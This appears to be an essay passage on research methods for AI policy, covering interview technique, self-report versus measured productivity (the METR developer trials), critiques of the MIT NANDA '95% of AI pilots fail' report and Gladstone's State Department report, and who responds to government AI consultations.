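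Interviewees may also want to please or impress the interviewer, so what they say depends partly on who is asking, as it did for the researcher whom pro-life activists assumed to be an opponent. Some interviewers deliberately adapt to this. Solarino and Aguinis describe how McDowell played dumb with older patriarchal men and was "superfast and well-informed" with younger ones. This probably got her better conversations, but it also made the two groups' answers harder to compare, because she presented herself differently to each. Knowledge of the subject helps too, and one team of researchers believed it had sometimes received extra information simply by appearing to know more than it did.

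Interviewers can defer too much to the people they interview. While studying why a British law had failed, Vaughan wrote its name as "Part 2A", and a law firm partner corrected it to "Part IIA". The correction left Vaughan feeling deferential and changed the rest of the research. Solarino and Aguinis warn of a "hostage syndrome", in which researchers suspend their judgement because the interviewee is powerful or charming. A graduate student interviewing a famous AI scientist would clearly be at risk of this.

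"What would change your mind?" is a good question for interviewees who may be trying to make a good impression, because it has no obviously flattering answer. For example, an official who predicts that a disclosure rule will drive start-ups abroad might say they would reconsider if start-up numbers had stayed stable two years after a similar rule elsewhere. The researcher can then check those numbers. If the official says nothing would change their mind, the prediction is closer to a statement of allegiance than a forecast.

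A researcher can also return to the same point later in the interview. In *Exploring Elite Political Attitudes*, Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman (1975) describe separating related questions when they interviewed American administrators and members of Congress, because they expected these interviewees to notice possible inconsistencies between their answers. Interview times were short and unpredictable, so they often had to follow the conversation instead.

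Solarino and Aguinis recommend re-asking an unanswered question in several ways, but warn that several questions on one subject can suggest that the interviewer didn't understand the first reply. The interviewer can avoid most of this difficulty by returning to the point later from a different angle. For example, they might ask early on how long safety testing takes, and half an hour later ask what the team did in the two weeks before its last release. The interviewer can then ask about any conflict between the answers. If the answers agree, the interviewee holds a stable belief, which may still be false.

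### Wording a question about a safety rule

"Would a mandatory safety rule slow down your releases?" is a poor question. It doesn't define the rule, so one person may imagine a two-page form and another a government licence. It mentions only one effect, which is negative. It also calls for a prediction, and an employee can give the company's position in a one-word answer.

A better question would be: "Think of the last model your team released. Which safety tests did you run first, how many days did each take, and what else was unfinished during those days?" The interviewer can then show the interviewee the draft rule and ask which of its tests would have been new.

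Suppose the team spent 20 days on tests while another team, starting the same day, spent 25 days preparing servers. If the rule requires ten more days of tests and these have to run after the old ones, testing takes 30 days and the release slips by five. If the new tests can run alongside the old ones, the release doesn't slip. Someone answering the poor question might well have said "ten days". The better question still covers only one release, and a company that knew about the rule in advance could plan around it, so the answer is a more informed forecast but not a measurement.

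How tightly to word a question depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Aberbach and colleagues asked officials whether a model of conflict or one of consensus better described American society. One replied that he was "being caught on the horns of a choice". The interviewer let him expand the alternatives, and a highly informative discussion followed. Aberbach and colleagues believed that many interviewees would have been less frank with a stricter questionnaire, although this was an impression from informal talk after the interviews. Looser questioning also meant that interviewers didn't always ask a question in exactly the same way, which makes answers harder to count. Aberbach and colleagues thought tighter questions probably worked better for specific facts and recollections, and looser ones for beliefs and values. A tightly worded question would therefore suit the number of days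 a test took, but a list of options would hide much of what an interviewee thinks a company owes the public before releasing a model. Solarino and Aguinis suggest leaving any closed questions until the end, since interviewees can become irritated if they get no chance to explain themselves.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

A statement tells a researcher little if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a reporting rule would delay releases. A company lobbyist would predict a delay 95% of the time if the rule would cause one, and 70% of the time if it wouldn't. When the lobbyist predicts a delay, the probability of one rises only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. If the lobbyist concedes that the rule would cause no delay, the probability of no delay rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%.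 The percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever a speaker's interest makes one answer much more likely than the other.

A speaker's interest is not always obvious. An AI executive who says that the company's own models are speeding up AI research may seem to be speaking against the company's interest, because the claim could invite regulation, but it also advertises the models to anyone who wants to do research faster. A former employee who criticises a laboratory may be acting on a grudge, so praise from that person would be more surprising and stronger evidence than criticism. Before giving a concession extra weight, the researcher should ask who would be pleased to hear it.

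### Anonymity

Many people who work in AI can speak frankly only if nobody can identify them. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, or fear that a competitor will benefit from what they say. The researchers whom Solarino and Aguinis surveyed relied mainly on confidentiality and neutrality to get honest answers. One said that some interviewees test the promise of confidentiality by asking who else has taken part, and relax when the researcher refuses to tell them. This evidence comes from researchers' experience, not a controlled comparison. Anonymity also removes only some of the motives for giving a slanted answer, since an unnamed lobbyist still has an interest in the policy outcome.

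Anonymity has a substantial drawback for readers, who can't look up an unnamed speaker's employer, shareholdings or past predictions, or tell whether three quotations come from three people unless the author labels them. Unnamed speakers can also exaggerate without the risk of having to face colleagues who read the result.

Anonymity is most useful when the speaker would be punished for telling the truth. An engineer who reveals that a test was skipped needs it, but a vice-president who says off the record that regulation harms innovation does not, because the company would willingly publish that view. The researcher can offer anonymity for particular statements instead of the whole interview, and ask the vice-president to put the general opinion on the record.

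When an interviewee is anonymous, a good description restores some of the information readers need to judge the testimony. For example, "an engineer who ran pre-release tests at a large developer until 2025 and holds no shares in it" shows what the speaker could have seen and might gain. In a small field, such a description may fit only two or three people, and the researcher then has to make it less specific. It may be better to make the employer vaguer before the financial interest, but the choice depends on which would expose the speaker. Researchers can also publish the interview questions without exposing anyone.

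Sometimes an outsider can examine evidence that readers can't see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, which few reports based on anonymous interviews tell them. They still can't check that evidence, and Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

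### Comparing self-reports with measured times

Honest people can be wrong about their own work. The best-known evidence of this in AI is a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on those projects, averaging two hours each.

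The developers listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After each task they recorded how long it had taken, and at the end they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered to pay them for accuracy.

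| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers estimated afterwards that they had needed about 48 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies about 71 minutes. Their estimate after doing the work was only slightly more accurate than their forecast beforehand.

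The measured times were self-reports too, although the developers typically recorded their screens, which allowed some checking. After each task a developer reported how long it had taken, but at the end the developer had to compare those times with how long the same tasks would have taken otherwise, which nobody had observed. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, so they weren't bad judges of time in general. But they were wrong about the difference that AI made. Interviewers ask executives for the same kind of comparison when they ask what a rule, a tool or a reorganisation has achieved.

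The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The AI tools they used are now well out of date. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the slowdown.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers had taken an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers had taken an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable because more developers now refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back some tasks they didn't want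 to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial was therefore probably missing the people and tasks that gained most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that it couldn't measure well by how much.

In this case, the timing data were misleading, and the developers explained why. They could not reliably estimate how much AI helped them, but they knew which tasks they had held back.

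METR (2026) returned to self-reports a few months later with more careful questions, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April and separating speed from value. For example, using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand is a huge gain in speed, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while three questions about the value of their work produced median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. An interviewer who asks only how much faster people work could therefore get a figure about twice as large as one who asks how much more they achieve.

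Respondents' answers were mostly consistent with one another, and METR discarded only 10 of 359 for poor quality. But METR noted that it had little way to test whether the answers were accurate. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better judges, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not describe technical workers generally.

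AI companies use similar surveys of their own staff as evidence about risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the report's survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define more precisely what it is measuring, and suggests that a third party should survey or interview the staff instead.

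METR came close to doing that in its autumn assessment. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees over 11 weeks and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. In informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be roughly right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

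The interviews were more useful for explaining the change. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each would have taken a day or two to code, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Neither could say how much each cause contributed, and METR's own estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was tentative.

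Company records avoid the problem of self-report but have other problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. An interviewer could ask Anthropic's engineers about that assumption, for example by having them go through the last AI-written code they merged and point out what they would have written differently.

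## Reading an AI policy report built on interviews

Readers of an AI policy report see only the author's summary of the interviews and perhaps a few quotations, and have to judge from those whether the conclusions follow. Even careful interviewing is of little use to them if the author doesn't explain how the interviews were conducted.

In 2013 the political scientists Bleich and Pekkanen proposed that authors who rely heavily on interviews add an "interview methods appendix". In it, the researcher lists the people they set out to interview and where that list came from, who refused or never replied, and whom they added at another interviewee's suggestion. The researcher also describes the format and length of the interviews, how they were recorded, and whether they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little new information. Readers also need the questions and an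 account of how the researcher turned the answers into findings.

Much of this fits into a table with a row for everyone the researcher approached. Bleich and Pekkanen illustrated theirs with an invented study of how the German state dealt with far-right parties. The researcher interviews mainstream politicians, civil servants and anti-racist groups. Two far-right politicians and two constitutional judges never reply, a third far-right politician accepts and then backs out, and a far-right party's lawyer declines. A list of completed interviews would look respectable, but the full table shows that every account of the far right comes from somebody else. The table's bottom row still rates overall saturation as high, which seems too high given that two of the five categories contain no interviews.

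### How much researchers usually disclose

In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel (2026) examined how well academics report their interviews. Among the 14,750 articles that thirteen leading political science journals published between 2000 and 2023, Tuncel found 145 that used elite interviews, and read each of those in full, along with any online appendix.

| Information | Share of the 145 articles that left it out |
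|---|---|
| Number of interviews | 26% |
| Format, such as structured or semi-structured | about 60% |
| How the researcher recruited people | 71% |
| Why interviewees were or weren't anonymous | 88% |
| A list of interviewees, even by role | 82% |
| The questions | 90% |

These articles had all passed peer review, so a consultancy that doesn't explain how it recruited interviewees is not unusual. An author who leaves out such details may still have interviewed well, and Tuncel faults the reporting rather than the research, but readers can't check whether the interviews were done well.

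Reporting has improved. Nearly all the articles that print their questions date from 2018 or later. Articles with an online appendix were more likely to list interviewees and explain decisions about anonymity, though this may be because careful researchers are more likely to write appendices. Tuncel singles out the appendix by Bush, Donno and Zetterberg (2024) as a model, which includes the interview guide, the response rate, a discussion of saturation and a list of interviewees. Only three of the 13 journals gave authors specific instructions on qualitative data, and the publisher of a policy report may have no such rules.

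### Coding and vague quantities

Researchers usually turn interview transcripts into findings by coding them, which means drawing up categories, such as "favours licensing", and marking each passage that fits. The results depend on which passages the coder decides fit each category. If an interviewee says, "I could live with a licence if the threshold were high enough," one coder could count that as support and another as opposition.

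To check for this, two people can code the same transcripts independently. The share of transcripts on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

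Suppose two coders read 40 transcripts, looking for reports of a skipped safety test. Each finds such reports in four transcripts, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 36 of the 40 transcripts, or 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each had found the theme in half the transcripts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.8. Percent agreement therefore overstates reliability most for rare themes, which may be the ones that matter in a safety report.

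Two coders can also agree because they share a mistake, such as assuming that "safety" always means filtering offensive output. An outsider might spot this if the author publishes the coding rules. Scholars who see themes as the researcher's own interpretation, as Braun and Clarke do, have less reason to want coders to match. But if an author reports a percentage, readers need some assurance that another person would have counted the same way.

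Many authors don't count, and write only that "many interviewees" or "several experts" held a view. In a study of 50 people, "many" might mean six or 45. Bleich and Pekkanen recommend giving both the percentage of all interviewees who held a view and the percentage of those who discussed the subject, because not everyone discusses every subject in loosely structured interviews. Suppose 12 of 40 interviewees call a duty to register AI models tolerable, and the subject came up in only 15 interviews. That is 30% of all interviewees, but 80% of those who discussed it. An author who gives only one of these figures can make the same interviews look like broad support or a minority view.

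### The claim that 95% of organisations got nothing from AI

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report built largely on interviews, reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" on generative AI. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, named the report as one of two supposed reasons for a sell-off of technology shares in August 2025, along with remarks by OpenAI's chief executive about a bubble. The report came from Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, and much of the press simply attributed the finding to MIT. An MIT spokesperson later described the work as unpublished and not peer-reviewed. Its only listed reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its four authors.

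Set against the items that readers need, the disclosure is uneven:

| Item | What Challapally and colleagues disclose |
|---|---|
| Whom they sought | No list; they interviewed people from 52 organisations |
| Refusals | No figures, but a warning that those who declined may differ |
| Recruitment | Survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences; nothing on how they found interviewees |
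| Questions | Both interview questionnaires, with 17 and 12 questions |
| Format | "Structured" in one place and "semi-structured" in another |
| Coding | Some charts based on coded interviews, with no coding rules or agreement figures |
| Saturation | Nothing |

The report printed its interview questions, which 90% of the articles Tuncel read did not do. It also listed several limitations, most of which the news coverage left out.

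Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, a Fortune article that brought the findings to a wide audience, described 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Kahn, also at Fortune, repeated those figures three days later. Both are more than double the report's own figures of 52 and 153. Estrada had interviewed the lead author, but the article doesn't explain where the larger figures came from. Other journalists couldn't easily check them because, according to the podcaster Wiblin (2026), the link to the report led to a form that required people to give their details and explain their interest.

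#### Where the 5% came from

The 95% figure comes from a chart about task-specific AI tools, such as software for analysing contracts. The chart shows that 60% of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had "successfully implemented" one. The headline treats the remaining 95% as failures, which, as Wiblin points out, includes organisations that never ran a pilot (80% of the total). Among those that did, 5 in 20 succeeded, or 25%.

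Elsewhere in the report, Challapally and colleagues give the same 5% as the share of AI pilots "extracting millions in value", the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of enterprises with AI built into their workflows at scale. These are shares of different things, so they could differ widely. For example, a company could run ten pilots and succeed with one.

The chart also doesn't support the claim of "zero return." According to a note beneath it, a tool is successful only if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a small benefit counts as a failure. The appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, pointed out that "unsuccessful"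 didn't mean no return and called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

The chart also shows that 40% of organisations had successfully implemented general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Challapally and colleagues give these tools little weight because they mainly help individuals work faster. Yet a productivity gain was enough for task-specific tools to count as successful. The report also states that employees' own AI accounts often give a better return than official projects, which is hard to reconcile with 95% of organisations getting no return.

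Challapally and colleagues asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return on investment from any generative AI deployment. They print the question but not the number who answered yes, which would have settled much of this.

#### How precise the 5% could be

The report describes the chart as based on individual interviews, with sample sizes that vary by category, so the base was probably 52 organisations or somewhat fewer. No whole number out of 52 makes exactly 5%, since two organisations would be 3.8% and three would be 5.8%.

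If three of the 52 organisations succeeded with these tools, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 16% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts), even assuming the 52 were a random sample of all organisations. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot is even less certain. About ten of the 52 (20%) ran one, and three successes out of ten give an interval of roughly 11% to 60%. Wiblin's 25% is a better reading of the chart than 5%, but it is also too uncertain to rely on.

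The sample wasn't random, so these intervals understate the uncertainty. Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties might be unusually experimental or unusually cautious, so they didn't know the direction of the bias. They mention calculating confidence intervals "where applicable" but don't report any.

The report also compares two success rates without giving the number of projects behind them. It says that partnerships with outside suppliers reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools that organisations built themselves. A few paragraphs later it concedes that it lacks precise data on how many projects of each kind there were, so it is unclear how anyone could calculate either rate. The combined rate would also have to lie between 33% and 67%, yet the chart implies that 25% of organisations with pilots succeeded. Perhaps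 a few organisations ran most of the successful pilots, or "deployment" was a looser standard than the chart's measure of success. Estrada then wrote that internal projects succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchases, although 33% is half of 67%, and Kahn also repeated this claim.

The report also gives its figure for personal use of AI in two different units. In the text, workers from more than 90% of the companies reported regularly using personal AI tools, but the chart below it is labelled as showing that 90% of employees do. One such employee is enough for a company to count towards the first figure. Fortune (2025), in an article published the day after Estrada's, used the company figure. Wiblin, though a careful critic, used the wrong unit when he wrote "over 90% of staff at all surveyed companies" in the summary of his own episode.

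#### What the authors stood to gain

Project NANDA develops protocols that let AI agents find and work with one another. MIT Media Lab's *Algorithms to Unlock The Internet of AI Agents* lists two of the report's authors, Ramesh Raskar and Chari, on the project. According to Wiblin, the other two were a Microsoft product manager working on agents and the founder of an agent start-up. The report concludes that companies' AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, that agents fix this, and that frameworks "like NANDA" will help decide which suppliers succeed. It explains what NANDA is but has no statement of competing interests.

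Kahn noted the incentive and saw no sign that it had skewed the results. The printed questionnaires give some reason to doubt that. They asked users whether their tools adapted over time "or feel static", and whether they had seen them improve from feedback. People who are asked those questions will tend to talk about learning. When the researchers asked people to rate common obstacles from 1 to 10, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and the quality of the models' output second. None of the five obstacles on the chart was a lack of learning or memory, though the researchers called learning the core barrier.

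The interviews still contain some useful evidence. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT because she could steer it. She wouldn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, though, because it forgot her clients' preferences. Even with a small sample, her account is good evidence that a user can prefer a cheap tool to an expensive one, and of why, at least with the models of early 2025. The report would have done less damage if it had included only findings like this.

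Critics of the report had interests as well. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells a database of AI case studies, and he argues that its 130 or more documented successes make a 95% failure rate impossible. He admits the database favours successes. A collection of successes, however large, can't show how many companies failed, so, like the report, it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate.

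### What Gladstone disclosed about its 200 conversations

Gladstone's report for the State Department made a bigger claim and drew on more people. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write in the executive summary of *Defense in Depth* that they developed their plan over thirteen months, "informed by conversations with over two hundred stakeholders". They also mention "formal and informal contacts" at the laboratories. CNN and GZERO Media both described the conversations as interviews, but "conversations" is the more modest word, since a conversation needn't involve prepared questions or notes.

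**Selection.** The summary lists the groups the authors spoke to: the American, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and the leading AI laboratories. It doesn't break down the 200 people by group, so a reader can't tell how many worked at a laboratory. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone already knew the field's main contributors, had tried to reach every important group with informed views, including people sceptical of AI risk, and had talked to executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams at the laboratories.

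This is a sensible way to choose people for what they know, and including capabilities teams guards against hearing only from people who are worried. But GZERO had also asked how Gladstone decided whom to take most seriously, and Harris explained only whom it talked to. Because the 200 people disagreed, the conclusions depend heavily on how Gladstone weighed their views.

The summary paraphrases only one interviewee, an unnamed safety researcher at a laboratory, who thought the risk would be most acute just as the technology seemed about to deliver its greatest benefits. Someone without inside knowledge could hold the same opinion, and the summary cites no interviewee for the claims that do require such knowledge. Harris and colleagues write that competition pushes laboratories to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security, but the summary gives no source for this. For the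 danger that thieves might steal advanced systems, they cite an earlier paper of their own.

Two of the summary's 14 references are to that paper, and most of the others are to press articles or public statements by the laboratories and their staff. The 200 conversations may well have confirmed all this in detail, but a reader of the summary can't distinguish what insiders told Gladstone from what was already public.

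Harris told GZERO that "many frontier lab executives and staff" wanted a more balanced approach, and that the government therefore had an opening for safeguards that important people inside the labs would welcome. The actual number matters a great deal here. Officials could expect some cooperation if 30 of 40 lab employees had told Gladstone this, but they should expect strong resistance if only five had, all of them on safety teams.

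**Dissent.** Harris and colleagues concede that some of their recommendations may be flawed and need vetting by experts, that the timing and degree of the risk are highly uncertain, and that excessive regulation could harm innovation. These are their own reservations, and the summary doesn't report what the sceptics told them or how many of the 200 people they consulted would have backed the plan's boldest ideas, such as criminal liability for some harms from AI and a new agency with licensing powers. They write that, after consulting experts, "we believe" the measures are proportionate. This is the view of the three authors, though a hurried reader may think that 200 people agreed.

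Harris also described workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction "red-teamed" the analysis, meaning they tried to find its faults. This is a good test that few interview-based reports go through. Readers would learn more from it if they knew which faults the specialists found and what Gladstone changed as a result.

**Authority and interest.** The cover page says that the contents are the authors' responsibility and don't reflect the State Department's views. Readers can easily mistake a commission for an endorsement, much as the MIT name lent weight to NANDA's 95% figure. Gladstone also had an interest, though a smaller one than NANDA's. GZERO described it as a four-person firm founded to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety, and Gladstone's plan called for more education and training on AI within government. That advice may be right, but following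 it could also increase demand for the firm's services.

Laboratory staff had good reasons to want confidentiality, which explains some of the missing detail. METR had the same problem in its assessment of Anthropic, but it told readers where evidence was missing. Gladstone could have done that too, and could have given some numbers without exposing anyone. A sentence such as "nine of the 14 laboratory staff who discussed security thought a foreign government could steal their employer's best model" would have been more useful to officials than the figure of 200.

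## Who answers a government consultation on AI

Gladstone chose the 200 people it talked to. In an open government consultation, people decide for themselves whether to respond, and only those who get past several obstacles do.

People can respond to a consultation only if they hear about it. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates industry standards, told its members the next day (*Respond to RFI*, ANSI, 2025). A freelance illustrator gets no such notice unless a union or campaign group sends one.

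Answering also takes time. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed responses of up to 15 pages and left respondents to pay their own costs. A company with policy staff can treat this as ordinary work. The notice also required a name and a statement approving publication, which could deter a laboratory employee who disagreed with their employer.

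Some consultations are hard to answer without specialist knowledge, and almost nobody answers one without a reason to care. Szymczak (2025), for example, runs a small design business for clients in the entertainment industry. In *Comment on Request for Information*, he wrote that AI companies had trained their systems on his work without his consent and were now competing with him for his clients.

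The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose 1% of American adults hear of a call, a fifth of those have time to answer, a fifth of those feel able to, and a tenth of those care enough. That leaves 4 in every 100,000, or about 10,000 out of 260 million adults. Among trade association staff, the same four shares might be 95%, 80%, 90% and 50%, so 34% would answer. These figures are only illustrative, but a change at one step can greatly change the total. If a newsletter raises the share of illustrators who hear of the call from 1% to 50%, fifty times as many will answer, even though no illustrator's views have changed.

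### Who takes part in the US and the EU

Individuals send most of the comments on AI that US agencies receive, but researchers' filtering can remove most of them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets on AI (a docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request). They dropped 10,452 comments as probably too short to contain much substance. Individuals sent 8,327 of these, so they sent at least 60% of all the comments. After further exclusions, including near-identical campaign letters, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses sent 709 of them (27%), more than any other group.

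Both descriptions of who takes part are accurate, so a reader who sees either should ask which comments the author counted. Tran and colleagues also downloaded some of the comments they studied from the website that hosts the Action Plan responses, so the Action Plan request alone may account for most of the 13,698.

Across all subjects, comments are even more unevenly distributed. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, about 25 million in a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation that attracted mass campaigns. Half of the individual provisions that drew any comment drew only one or two.

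Spangher and colleagues also used a language model to identify the main kind of argument each group made. Costs and jobs accounted for 63% of industry's arguments but only 7% of individuals'. Individuals' arguments were spread across many topics, including the environment (35%) and health (20%). Labour unions wrote mostly about safety and costs, so a consultation that unions never hear about may miss most of the arguments about accidents at work, as well as some votes for one side. Nearly one in ten individual comments was technical, so individuals supply more than opinions.

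The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI white paper, which preceded the AI Act, received 1,215 contributions. According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal for the Act, 406 came from citizens (33%), 352 from companies and business associations (29%), 160 from civil society organisations and 152 from academic and research institutions.

### Australia, Colombia and the United States

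*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three national consultations on AI. Australia asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI and received 510 submissions, of which it published 447. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in 2024 about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and received 326. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI and received 73.

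| Respondents | Australia (447 published) | US (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms | 24% | 9% | 25% (private sector) |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% (academia) |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Business associations | 7% | 3% | not listed separately |
| Government | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

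Colombia's response form explains much of why ordinary people seem to have responded to the American consultation in large numbers but hardly at all to the Colombian one. The form was designed for individuals and asked about their sector, expertise, sex, ethnicity and disability status. Of the 73 respondents, 42 gave academia as their sector. In the other two countries, Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by how they described themselves or their organisations. A lecturer writing in a personal capacity could therefore count as an individual in the United States and as academia in Colombia. Aaronson and Moreno also found it difficult to match Colombian comments reliably to people or organisations.

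Of the 241 individuals in the American figure, 81 were anonymous. Some gave an occupation such as "artist" or "systems engineer", but readers can't tell who employed the rest. The anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models. They may have been hobbyists and independent programmers who use such models, but employees of companies that release those models would look the same in the data.

Outreach probably explains more of the difference in numbers. Colombia's consultation lasted nine days. The ministry had released the draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. A social media post followed with only five days left. People who already followed the ministry's work were the most likely to find the draft and respond in time, and nearly 80% of respondents listed education, research and innovation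 among their areas of expertise. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments, but they found no changes marked in the document.

NTIA allowed about five weeks for comments. Its head announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and Aaronson and Moreno found little other outreach beyond official channels. The call had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. These conditions would have suited people who already understood the dispute over open models and had a stake in it.

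Australia gave people nine weeks to respond to a discussion paper, and its officials held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. These meetings drew 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions, but the government didn't release the attendees' names, so outsiders can't tell whether the meetings brought in new participants or the same organisations that had sent submissions.

Australia received about 19 submissions per million people, while Colombia and the US each received between 1 and 1.5. Australia's extra outreach may have contributed, but Australia also asked a broader question than NTIA did, and during its consultation a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. The three countries differ in at least four ways,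 so comparing them can't separate the causes.

Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded. That test is harsh, since 1% of Americans would be more than three million people, and officials who wanted to know how open models affect security research might learn more from 30 well-chosen laboratories. The criticism is stronger where a government claims to have heard from the public.

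### The request for ideas on the US AI Action Plan

The White House's request of February 2025 was much more open than NTIA's. It listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to intellectual property, with no specific questions, and was open for just over five weeks, until 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments within a week of the deadline. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 on its page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, after removing duplicates and submissions that didn't address the request. The page doesn't give the number removed, so a reader can't tell how many of the original submissions came from campaigns.

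According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations filed about 755 of the responses and individuals more than 9,000. Nearly all the individuals raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Copyright was one of about twenty topics the government listed, but it dominated the responses because illustrators, writers and musicians could lose their living and had organisations that could reach them. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported that more than 400 Hollywood actors, directors and others signed one open letter. A count of submissions would give that letter the same weight as Szymczak's.

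Other consultations support this explanation. The US Copyright Office received 10,371 comments when it asked about AI in 2023, according to IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025). But when the office that handled the Action Plan responses asked about the government's AI research strategy in April 2025, NITRD published only 333 responses. The window was a week shorter than the Action Plan's, and some people may not have written twice because officials had promised to consider the earlier responses again, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold drop. NTIA received a similar number of comments, 326, on open models.

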